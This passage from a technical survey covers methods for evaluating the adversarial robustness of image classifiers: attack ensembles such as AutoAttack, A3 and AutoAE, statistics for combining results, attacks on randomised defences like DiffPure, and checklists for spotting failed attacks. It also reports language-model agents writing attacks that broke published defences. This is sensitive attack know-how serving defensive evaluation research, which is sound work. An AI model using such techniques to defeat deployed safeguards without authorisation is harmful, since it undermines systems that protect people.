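Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD that had fixed step sizes, on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the rescaled margin loss. Most of the exceptions were models on which constant steps of 2ε worked best. They suspect that the gradients of these models are of little use, and that PGD with such long steps works more like a random search.

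AutoAttack runs 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 gradient-free queries on an image that withstands all four of its attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 without a random component, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used up to 36,000 steps per image, in 180 restarts of 200 steps.

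Any of the four attacks can fail badly when used alone. On the model where it did worst, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the targeted version of Auto-PGD.

Even together, AutoAttack's four attacks can miss many errors if their fixed budget is too small. The CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein then gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, and it alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 test images. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't present it as the strongest possible attack.

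### Letting a program tailor the attack

A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a defence that its designers did not foresee. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents A3, a program that assembles an attack for each classifier. It can choose from eight attack algorithms with many settings, a range of loss functions and some changes to the network. Changing the network helps when a defence contains a part that blocks gradients, such as image compression. A3 can search for errors on a copy of the network that omits this part or uses a smooth substitute for it when calculating gradients. It then checks the resulting images on the original network.

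The search has four stages:

1. Choose the change to the network that works best with a default attack.
2. Try 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on about 100 images, using earlier results to decide what to try next.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and repeat until one combination remains.
4. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, then search for a second attack on the rest, and after that for a third.

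The fourth stage keeps A3 from choosing three strong attacks that all cause errors on the same images. A3 ranks candidates by the number of errors they cause and uses cross-entropy only when those numbers are close.

Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers. A3 found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more errors on ten of them and about the same number on the rest. The table shows robust accuracy for some of these classifiers.

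| Classifier | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, Gowal and others (2021) | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Adversarially trained, Zhang and others (2021) | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Transforms its inputs, Guo and others (2018) | 22.3% | 12.1% |
| Adversarially trained, with random rotation of inputs | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Can reject inputs, Stutz and others (2020) | 77.6% | 39.5% |
| The same, with eight attacks instead of three | 77.6% | 26.9% |

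Five of the classifiers used adversarial training and were among the best on RobustBench. On these, the results from A3 and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.08 points. A3's search took 9 to 13 hours per classifier on one GPU. The attacks it produced ran faster than AutoAttack, but with the search time included, A3 was slower on all five. A3 therefore adds little when testing a conventional adversarially trained network, but using AutoAttack alone would greatly overstate the robustness of a classifier that can reject inputs.

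A3 can also fail when its time limit is too short. On a version of Xiao and colleagues' model with adversarial training, AutoAttack left 64.9% accuracy and A3 left 63.6%. This close agreement was misleading, because A3 had limited each attack to three seconds per image. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.7%. At that limit, the search took almost 26 hours, and the tailored attack took another 38 hours to run.

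The library of parts also limits what the search can find. A3 reduced one defence to 3.1% accuracy, but human experts had already written an attack that reduced it to zero. Yao and colleagues expect that experts will still be needed to invent new kinds of attack, while the program takes over much of the trial and error.

### Building a better fixed set

AutoAE searches a smaller space, choosing only which attacks to run and for how many steps. Liu, Peng and Tang, in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, published it in 2023. The program begins with an empty set. It then repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps t with the highest value of

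(share of inputs newly broken) / t

until no attack breaks anything new or the next addition would exceed the budget. In the earlier ten-input example, suppose the set already contains configuration A. B would break two more inputs and C only one. If B takes 100 steps and C takes 40, AutoAE adds C first, because one input per 40 steps is a better rate than two per 100.

This method provably breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many inputs as the best possible set could with the same total number of steps. The proof relies on each input breaking only once, so adding an attack to a set never breaks more new inputs than adding it to a smaller part of that set. The guarantee covers only the candidate attacks, classifier and images that AutoAE used to build the set, so the set may not work on another classifier.

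In practice, attack sets built with one network have worked on others. Liu and colleagues built one set for ℓ∞ limits and one for ℓ2 limits, each with a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and ran them unchanged on 45 models from RobustBench. The ℓ∞ set uses 633 steps, a third of AutoAttack's maximum, and more than half of them go to MultiTargeted. The sets found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on every model, but the gain was less than 0.1 percentage points on 35 of the 45. The two largest gains were 3.3 and 1.4 points. Neither set includes a gradient-free attack, so both would probably miss many errors on classifiers with misleading gradients.

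Liu and colleagues also built a set for the top CIFAR-10 model and reported 46.3% accuracy, compared with 66.5% under the general set. A 20-point drop would be very unusual for an adversarially trained model, since A3's tailored attacks changed the results for such models by less than a tenth of a point. Liu and colleagues do not analyze the figure further, so it is weak evidence of how much tailoring can lower accuracy.

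### Tuning one attack automatically

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) automated the tuning of a single attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN). For each image, FMN looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so one run gives the error at every value of ε. They combined three losses with several optimisers and step-size schedules to make 12 configurations, then tuned each one's remaining settings by Bayesian optimisation.

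Bayesian optimisation is useful when each trial takes a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model that predicts the result of any settings and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The next trial uses settings whose predicted result is either good or very uncertain. Mura and colleagues ran 32 trials per configuration. They spread the first eight across the range of settings and used the model to choose the other 24. Tuning one configuration took about four and a half minutes on one GPU, so all 12 would take just under an hour.

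Mura and colleagues tuned FMN on one set of images and tested it on another, using nine CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. On CIFAR-10, the configuration that ranked first in tuning left the models with 1.9 to 3.9 points less accuracy than FMN's default settings did. They count seven wins in nine against the better of two Auto-PGD attacks, but only by taking the best of three tuned configurations on the test images. The first-ranked configuration alone won on four models, lost on four and tied on one. On ImageNet, it beat Auto-PGD on all three models by 0.5 to 1.1 points. They did not compare it with the full AutoAttack.

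Mura and colleagues may have missed some errors because they tuned for the smallest median change but reported accuracy at ε = 8/255. The smallest median change was between 11/255 and 13/255 on the CIFAR-10 models. On four of the nine models, the configuration ranked second or third found more errors at 8/255 than the one ranked first. A tester who cares about one value of ε should tune for the most errors at that value.

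### Which attacks to include

A search can only choose from the attacks on its list of candidates, and benchmarks can help a tester draw up that list. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarised results on nine networks from AttackBench, which scores each attack against the combined result of all the attacks. The benchmark gives every attack the same total allowance of forward and backward passes through a network, so hidden restarts bring no advantage. It also keeps the best change found during a run, even if the attack's own code would have returned the last one. σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD were consistently near the top.

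The same algorithm can perform very differently in different software libraries. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences largely to details such as the loss function and the number of restarts. A report that lists only "Auto-PGD" therefore doesn't identify the configuration.

The best candidates also depend on the data. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split known attacks into components and recombined them. Four losses, three ways of weighting gradients, three norms, four optimisers and two yes-or-no options gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They tested these on seven datasets, including images, network traffic, malware and phishing sites, and found that the attacks' ranking depended heavily on the dataset, the threat model and whether the network had adversarial training.

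As a standard of comparison, they defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack. For each budget, it takes the result of whichever attack leaves the lowest accuracy. The budget can include computing time as well as the size of the change:

budget = size of the change + θ × computing time

where θ is how much the attacker cares about time. None of the 576 attacks was the best at every budget. On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues also looked for the attack that needed the smallest change to push accuracy below 1%. It was a new combination under all three norms. Compared with the best known attack, it needed a budget 41% smaller under ℓ0, 50% smaller under ℓ2 and 8% smaller under ℓ∞. Plain PGD came 49th of the 192 ℓ∞ attacks.

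The 1% threshold favours attacks that eventually break the last few digits. FAB broke most digits with very small changes but never pushed accuracy below 1%, so it ranked behind attacks that needed much larger changes for most digits. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore prefer to compare attacks over the whole range of budgets.

The Pareto Ensemble Attack is also a more lenient standard than AttackBench's. It picks one attack for all inputs at each budget, which corresponds to the worst single-configuration error. AttackBench picks the best attack for each image, which corresponds to the per-input worst-case error, so an attack could match the first standard perfectly and still fall short of the second.

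### Attacks written by AI agents

A3 can only combine parts that people have already programmed, whereas an AI agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language models could do this for published defences of image classifiers. The benchmark contained 51 implementations from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Each agent had to produce altered versions of 1,000 images within a fixed limit. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on these images fell below half its clean accuracy.

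| Model behind the agent | Research defences broken (of 51) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |
| o1 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also broke 13 of the 24 course defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of these but fewer of the research defences, which the paper counts as six in one place and nine in another. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. The cost per defence ranged from $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with o1.

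These rates date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because much stronger models have appeared since. Even then, an agent was cheap enough to add to almost any evaluation. An agent's failure is weak evidence that a defence is robust, because many failures came from trouble getting the research code to work. A success is easy to check by running the classifier on the altered images, but it is an imprecise measure of robustness, because a defence counts as broken whether its accuracy falls to 40% or to zero.

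### Fixed or tailored

The main advantage of a fixed set of attacks is that results are comparable. If two laboratories run the same version of AutoAttack under the same threat model, neither can make its own classifier look better by choosing weaker settings. Tailored attacks lose this advantage when one classifier gets more effort than another. The adversarially trained version of Xiao and colleagues' model had 63.6% accuracy under A3's short time limit and 17.7% under the long one. If a tester used the short limit for this model and the long limit for a rival with a true robust accuracy of 50%, the rival could wrongly rank lower, and the reader might not notice.

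Part of the remedy is to use the same search procedure for every classifier, instead of the same attack configuration. Each classifier gets the same list of candidate configurations, number of trials and time limit, but may end up with a different attack. This makes the search effort comparable, though the list may still suit some defences better than others.

People who design defences can also overfit to a fixed set of attacks, because they know which attacks the test will use and can keep changing a defence until its score rises. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose a team trains 20 equally robust networks, and AutoAttack overstates their robust accuracy by random amounts with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the accuracy of the highest-scoring network will be overstated by almost two points more than that of a typical one. The same danger arose in Li and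 colleagues' TRADES experiments.

For a conventional adversarially trained network, a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack or AutoAE's is usually enough for a comparison, since further searching has rarely changed the result by more than a few tenths of a percentage point. A defence that rejects inputs, adds randomness or blocks gradients also needs a tailored attack, because the fixed set may miss tens of points of error. The tester should still run the fixed set and report that result separately, so that readers can compare the defence with other classifiers. The tailored attack can then raise the lower bound on the true worst-case error.

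## Combining the results input by input, and allowing for chance

After running a fixed set of attacks, and perhaps a tailored one, the tester has to combine the results into a single per-input worst-case error. Once one attack configuration makes the classifier misclassify an input, no later result can change that input's score, so the tester can stop attacking it.

### The procedure

```
for each test input x with correct label y:
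    if classifier(x) ≠ y:  saved[x] = x
for each configuration, cheapest first:
    for each x with no saved entry:
        x′ = attack(configuration, x)
        if x′ obeys the threat model and classifier(x′) ≠ y:
            saved[x] = x′
error = number of saved entries / number of test inputs
```

The order of the configurations changes the total running time but not the result. Suppose a fast attack takes one second per input and breaks half of 1,000 inputs, while a thorough attack takes 100 seconds per input. Running the fast attack first, and the thorough one only on the 500 unbroken inputs, takes 1,000 + 500 × 100 = 51,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. Starting with the thorough attack takes at least 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

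The drawback is that later configurations run only on the inputs where earlier ones failed, so the tester doesn't learn the later ones' fixed-attack errors. Comparing configurations requires running each one on every input.

The inner-loop check should use the saved input itself, because buggy attack code may report a success that breaks the rules. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that may change only a few pixels but can set them to any value. For every success, it reruns the classifier and confirms that the answer is wrong, that no more pixels than allowed have changed, and that all values are legal. The tester should also save the input in the format an attacker would submit. If the system accepts ordinary image files, each colour value must be a whole number from 0 to 255, and rounding can undo an error that depended on fractions.

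### From one error to a whole curve

A small change to the loop gives the error at every perturbation limit. For each input i, the tester keeps the size rᵢ of the smallest change that caused an error. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong have rᵢ = 0, and inputs that no attack broke have no rᵢ. Then

error(ε) = (number of inputs with rᵢ ≤ ε) / n

If the smallest changes that cause errors on four of five inputs are 0, 2, 5 and 11, and no attack succeeds on the fifth, the error is 20% at ε = 1, 60% at ε = 8 and 80% at ε = 16. The loop must now keep attacking broken inputs, because a later configuration may find a smaller change.

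Some attacks look for the smallest change directly. PGD instead needs ε in advance, but Carlini and colleagues point out that a binary search on each input avoids running it at every value. To find the smallest whole-number limit from 1 to 16 at which PGD succeeds, the tester starts at 8, then tries 4 after a success or 12 after a failure, and so on. This takes at most five runs instead of 16. Because PGD can fail at 8 and still succeed at 6, the tester should record every success. A change of size 6 is also allowed at every larger limit, so the combined curve can never fall as ε grows.

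Attacks that minimise the change can miss many errors at a particular limit. *Propose with the Gradient* tested one of them, σ-zero, on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks with at most 20 pixels changed. σ-zero left 19% to 37% of the images correctly classified, while sparse-AutoAttack, a set of three attacks designed for a fixed number of pixels, left 5% to 14%. If the threat model names one limit, the tester should also attack at that limit and add the successes to the curve.

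### A confidence interval for the combined error

If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, every saved entry proves an error, so tuning an attack on the test inputs can't create false errors on them, however many settings the tester tries. Tuning a classifier on its test set, by contrast, can make it look more accurate than it is.

Chance still matters when the tester generalises from the tested inputs to others. Suppose a fixed list of configurations breaks 560 of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. Each input contributes a single 0 or 1, even if the 1 took thousands of attempts, so the per-input error is an ordinary average. Its standard error is

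√(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 52.9% to 59.1%. With 10,000 inputs it would extend only one point each way.

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If the attacks break none of 1,000 inputs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a classifier with a true error of 0.3% would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Intervals such as Wilson's work in this range and are available in statistical software.

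The interval estimates how often the same list of configurations would succeed on new inputs of the same kind. The true worst-case error may be higher than the interval's upper end, because all the configurations may miss the same errors.

The lower end of the interval is more useful, and it holds even if the tester tuned every attack setting on these 1,000 inputs. The share of these inputs for which some allowed perturbation causes an error is an unbiased estimate of the true worst-case error, and tuning cannot make the attacks succeed on more than that share. The tester can therefore be 97.5% confident that the true worst-case error is at least 52.9%, provided the test inputs were not used to build the classifier.

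Repeating the attack from new random starting points doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of images, because the images stay the same. *Propose with the Gradient* ran its own attack three times on 1,000 ImageNet images and one robust network, XCiT. Robust accuracy averaged 26.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs. The standard error from the choice of images is 1.4 points, seven times as large.

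### The winner's luck

The worst single-configuration error does need a correction for tuning if the tester wants to estimate the winning configuration's error on new inputs. If twenty configurations each have a true error of 50%, and the tester runs each on its own 100 inputs, each result has a standard error of five points. The highest of the twenty results will be about 59% on average, but the winning configuration will average 50% if the tester runs it again on new inputs.

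All 59 errors are real, but the winner owes its lead to easy inputs. When every configuration faces the same inputs, an easy sample raises all twenty results together and gives none of them a lead. The bias then depends only on how often the configurations disagree. As an approximation,

expected excess = 1.87 × √( p(1 − p)/n ) × √(1 − ρ)

Here p is the common true error, n is the number of inputs, and ρ is the correlation between two configurations' results on the same input. The factor 1.87 is the average maximum of twenty draws from a standard normal distribution. With separate inputs, ρ is 0 and the excess is 9.3 points. If ρ is 0.9, any two configurations disagree on 5% of the inputs and the excess falls to 3.0 points. With 1,000 shared inputs and the same ρ, the excess is 0.9 points.

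Whether the tester needs separate inputs for tuning depends on the claim. A tester who wants to find as many errors as possible in one classifier can tune on the test inputs. The tester needs separate inputs to predict how well an attacker who must pick a configuration in advance will do, or to claim that one attack is stronger than another or that a setting will work elsewhere. For example, Mura and colleagues' automatically tuned attack lost its lead over Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10 when its configuration was chosen using only the tuning images.

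### Held-out tuning in practice

*Propose with the Gradient* is a good example of separate tuning. Its attack, GRS, starts with a set of randomly changed pixels. It repeatedly swaps some of them for others, using the gradient to suggest which, and keeps a swap only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. An earlier version, GRS₀, was weak on ImageNet, so the researchers compared nine variants on 500 images and two networks, with a limit of 50 pixels. They then tested the best variant on 1,000 other images, adding three networks they had not used to choose it.

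| Network | Extra errors on the 500 tuning images | Extra errors on the 1,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Salman and others | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| ResNet-50, Wong and others | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |
| ResNet-18, Salman and others | Not used | 1.6 points |
| XCiT | Not used | 1.5 points |
| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | Not used | 0.9 points |

On the two networks used for tuning, the average gain was about 2.5 points on both sets of images, so luck on the tuning images explains little of it. The gains on the other three networks were smaller, and the last could be due to chance (p = 0.15). But on two of these three, GRS₀ had left few images unbroken, which limited the possible gain. Compared with GRS₀, GRS cut the number of unbroken images by between a fifth and a third on every network except XCiT, where the cut was only 5%. The new settings therefore seem to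 transfer better to some networks than to others.

The same study shows why comparisons should use the results for each image and not just the averages. On XCiT, GRS left 26.4% of the test images unbroken and sparse-AutoAttack left 28.4%. If the attacks had used separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the two-point difference would be about two points. But both attacked the same images and got the same result on 920 of them. Of the other 80, GRS alone broke 50 and sparse-AutoAttack alone broke 30. McNemar's test gives the probability that 80 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly. That probability is about 3%, so the difference is probably real.

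The study made 18 main comparisons between GRS and sparse-AutoAttack. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one apparent difference. GRS was significantly stronger in eight comparisons and significantly weaker in one, which is far more differences than chance would explain.

Two attacks with equal average success can also succeed on different images. On CIFAR-10, the study tested GRS and GRS₀ in 13 settings, with 21,000 attacked images in total. Each version broke exactly 256 images that the other missed, so their overall success was equal, but running both would break 1.2 percentage points more images than running either one. A second run of GRS₀ with another random seed added about as much, so this gain does not show that the two versions have different strengths. Much of the disagreement may come from the randomness of the search, in which case restarting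 either version would work as well as running both.

### Classifiers that answer at random

Some defences add fresh randomness every time they classify an input. Such a classifier may label an image "ship" on one run and "truck" on the next, so a single wrong answer no longer proves that an attacker would succeed. The 0-1 loss on an input becomes q, the probability of a wrong answer on one run.

If q is 10% and the tester makes twenty tries, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A tester who counts only the most successful try on each input would report an error of 88% for inputs that fool the classifier one time in ten.

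Goodfellow suggests choosing the candidate that does best on average over several calls to the classifier. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. If twenty candidates all have a q of 10% and the tester scores each on 20 draws, the best will score about 24% on average. The tester therefore has to score the chosen input again on draws that played no part in the choice. The whole procedure has three steps:

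1. At each step of the search, average the gradient over m draws of the randomness.
2. Score the resulting candidates on several draws each, and keep the one with the highest error.
3. Score that candidate on fresh draws, and use only this score in the final error.

The averaging in step 1 has the name expectation over transformation (EoT). In symbols, with r₁ to r_m as the draws, the search climbs

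(1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(x′, y, rⱼ)

A direction computed from a single draw may work only for that draw. Averaging the directions from m draws favors changes that work for many draws, and the random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

How to turn q into a score depends on how often the attacker may submit the same input. An attacker with one submission succeeds with probability q. If the attacker can submit the input N times and needs only one success, the chance of success grows with N just as it does with the number of restarts. The defender can also change this chance by classifying each input several times and taking a majority vote.

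| Chance of error on one draw | At least one error in 11 draws | Majority of 11 draws wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 0.03% |
| 60% | More than 99.9% | 75% |

Voting almost eliminates errors on the first input but makes them more likely on the second, because it favours the more common answer. Voting also changes the classifier, so the tester has to attack the system with the vote included.

### Diffusion-based purification

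The main recent disputes about randomness concern diffusion-based purification. This defence adds random noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change. The standard example is DiffPure, from 2022. Its original evaluation gave 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

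Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, attacked DiffPure again, computing exact gradients through the whole process. They found a fault in the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, which accepts a candidate as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once. Their corrected version runs the classifier 20 times on each candidate and keeps the one the classifier gets right least often.

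| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, one draw per gradient | 69.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, ten draws per gradient | 56.0% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws per gradient | 48.9% |
| AutoAttack for randomised classifiers | 62.1% |
| The same, with candidates scored over 20 draws | 56.3% |

The correction also lowered robust accuracy by about ten points on two other purification defences. The measured error is too high if a lucky draw is itself the final score, but too low if the lucky draw only ends the search and a new draw gives the final score, because the attack has stopped at a candidate that rarely works. This second case makes the classifier look more robust than it is. The corrected attack still uses its 20 draws to choose a candidate, so the final score needs new ones. The changed code is available in Liu, Liu and colleagues' *ADDT/Fixed AutoAttack* (2025).

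Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue in *DiffBreak* (2025) that DiffPure is weaker still. They found faults in how earlier attack programs computed gradients through the purification process. They also call it statistically invalid to score each image on a single draw, as most earlier evaluations had done. This criticism is right for one image, since a single 0 or 1 gives little information about q, but it goes too far for an average over many images. One fresh draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of the error for an attacker with one submission, and more draws only make it more precise.

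Their better argument is that many attackers can submit an input repeatedly, for example to a spam filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts. Over ten draws, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.2% when an image counted as broken if any draw gave a wrong answer, and 39.5% when the majority vote decided the answer. Both figures come from only 256 images, so their standard errors are about two and three points respectively, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

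These scores need care because the protocol tests for "any wrong answer" at every step of the attack. With up to 100 steps, an image can face up to 1,000 draws. Even if q stayed at 1% throughout, at least one of 1,000 draws would almost certainly give an error. Anyone using this protocol should save the final image and test it on ten fresh draws, which is what a real attacker with ten submissions would get.

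Different scoring rules also make it hard to tell how much the corrected gradients contributed. Kassis and colleagues report reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 30.9%, compared with the 56.3% that Liu and colleagues found under the same protocol. But Kassis and colleagues describe that protocol as counting an image as broken if any of 20 draws fails, while Liu and colleagues describe using the 20 draws to pick the candidate with the lowest accuracy. If the two groups scored differently, part of the 25-point drop comes from the scoring. DiffHammer, an attack designed for purification, allows a cleaner comparison because an image counted as broken if any of ten draws failed in both cases. Under that attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 22.7% with the original program and 10.2% with the corrected gradients.

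Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote. The attack limits a perceptual measure of how much the image changes, not how far each pixel moves, so the result belongs to a different threat model and doesn't replace the 39.5% figure.

Researchers disagree about how much protection the randomness itself provides, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that how to treat it properly is still debated. One way to investigate is to fix the noise and attack the resulting deterministic classifier. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) measured 67% robust accuracy for DiffPure with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and 88% with fresh noise. The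 paper concludes that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise, a step that was deterministic in the version it tested.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When their attack was given every random value in advance, two versions of the defence lost most of their robustness. Their use of exact gradients may explain the disagreement, since a weaker attack would leave more accuracy under fixed noise. The 2023 result is suspicious in any case, because an attacker can easily search for a change that works against two known patterns at once. The jump from 67% to 83% therefore suggests that the attack performed poorly against even a little randomness.

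An attacker who can predict the noise has more power than one who knows only how the system generates it. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defense may keep fresh randomness secret, but they ask testers to state in the threat model what the attacker knows about it. If the system uses a predictable random seed, the relevant figure is the accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise.

Adding more noise to a defence can raise its measured robustness without making errors much rarer. Liu and colleagues added an extra random stage to DiffPure. Its accuracy under PGD with ten draws per gradient rose from 56.0% to 59.8%, while its clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 85.3%. They attribute such gains to gradients varying more between draws, which makes a ten-draw average less accurate. Newer defences such as *NADD* (2026) also amplify noise. If the gradients vary twice as much, the tester needs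 four times as many draws to estimate their average equally well, so using ten draws on every defence favours the noisier ones.

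## Checking whether the attack was strong enough

The combined error may still be far below the true worst-case error, because every configuration may have missed the same errors. Some tests can reveal this by checking the results against rules that a complete search would always follow. For example, allowing larger changes can't reduce the error a complete search finds, so if the measured error falls when larger changes are allowed, the attack missed something.

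### More steps and larger changes

Carlini and colleagues put many such checks into a checklist. One of the simplest is to double the number of steps and see whether the error rises, which would mean the search was too short. For example, seven steps were too few for the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps and adding steps until the curve is flat. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks with a step size of 1/255 generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some cases have needed a million.

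A flat curve means only that more steps of the same kind won't help. In the earlier one-pixel example, a search that starts at 113 and takes steps of 1 ends up alternating between 115 and 116. Its curve stays flat however many steps the tester adds, even though every value above 125 produces an error. The tester needs to check other starting points, step sizes and losses separately.

The tester should also plot each configuration's error against ε. Unlike the combined curve from the previous section, these curves can fall as ε grows. A fall shows that the search missed errors at the larger ε, usually because its settings worked only at a small ε.

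The tester knows in advance how high the error must be at the right-hand end of the plot. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, no classifier can do better than guessing, so the error with ten equally common classes must be at least 90%. With no limit, the error must be 100%, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a ship with one of a truck. An attack that leaves 20% accuracy in either case has missed errors that certainly exist, and its result at 8/255 deserves little trust. Passing this check is weaker evidence about the attack's strength at 8/255, because errors are much easier to find when the attacker can make such large changes.

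Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a classifier that adds randomness by fixing the random values and attacking it again. If the attack still fails, it is probably flawed.

### Comparing with attacks that use no gradients

An attacker who has the weights can do everything an attacker without them can. Gradient-based attacks should therefore find at least as many errors as gradient-free ones, and Carlini and colleagues ask testers to check this input by input. The number of inputs that only the gradient-free attack broke should be very small.

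Uesato and colleagues made this comparison with SPSA, a method that estimates slopes from the classifier's outputs. At each step it draws a random direction v, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and measures the loss L a short distance δ forwards and backwards along it:

estimated slope for number i = ( L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) ) / (2δvᵢ)

SPSA averages this estimate over many directions, then moves and projects as PGD does. Because δ is finite, the estimate can be unaffected by small bumps that would distort an exact gradient.

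An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of the images withstood PGD but not SPSA, as expected for a network with usable gradients. By contrast, PixelDefend, which adjusts each image to make it more probable according to an image model before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy on FGSM images made on the undefended network but only about 10% under SPSA.

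A good result in this comparison makes masked gradients less likely, but both attacks may still miss the same errors. Gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, so a short one may find nothing new only because it stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient-free attacks currently do badly against randomised classifiers. Testing with random noise takes less computation, using a few hundred thousand random points for each of about a hundred images. If noise finds an error that the other attacks missed, the tester can improve those attacks.

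Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and note that some of the strongest defences they knew did not pass them all.

### Measuring how the search went

The checks so far use only the attack's final results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) also covers what happens during the search. It defines six warning signs, each with a suggested fix.

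| Indicator | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Use a simple substitute for the blocking part when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over random draws or nearby points |
| Silent success | The search passed through an error but returned another point | Save the best point found |
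| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute network but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the change | Change the loss |

For incomplete optimisation, let Bₜ be the highest loss that the search has reached by step t, out of n steps. The warning appears if

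(Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁₀) / (Bₙ − B₀) ≥ 1%

If the loss climbs from 0.5 to 2.9 in the first 90 steps and reaches 3.0 in the last ten, the ratio of the increase in the last ten steps to the total increase is 0.1 / 2.5, or 4%, so the search needs more steps. This check misses a search stuck at a low local maximum, because its ratio is zero.

The tester checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on a few images before running the attack, since a fault in either would make the whole run useless. After the run, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these problems is present, the tester runs it again with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

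Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven published defences, using 100 images for each.

| Defence | Warnings under the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | All except unavailable gradients and transfer failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
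| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and others | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

Some of the faults were trivial. On k-winners-take-all, the defence by Xiao and colleagues that AutoAttack also struggled with, the original attack found misclassified versions of 23 of the 100 images but then returned later versions that the network classified correctly. Returning the misclassified versions would have cut accuracy from 67% to 44% without any further search.

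Auto-PGD would have exposed only some of these defences. Defensive distillation had 99% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, but 0% when it used the rescaled margin loss. The detector had 3% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68% with the margin loss. With the more effective loss for each defence, accuracy fell to 3% or less on four of the seven, but only to 12% on the random transformations, 28% on k-winners-take-all and 51% on JPEG compression.

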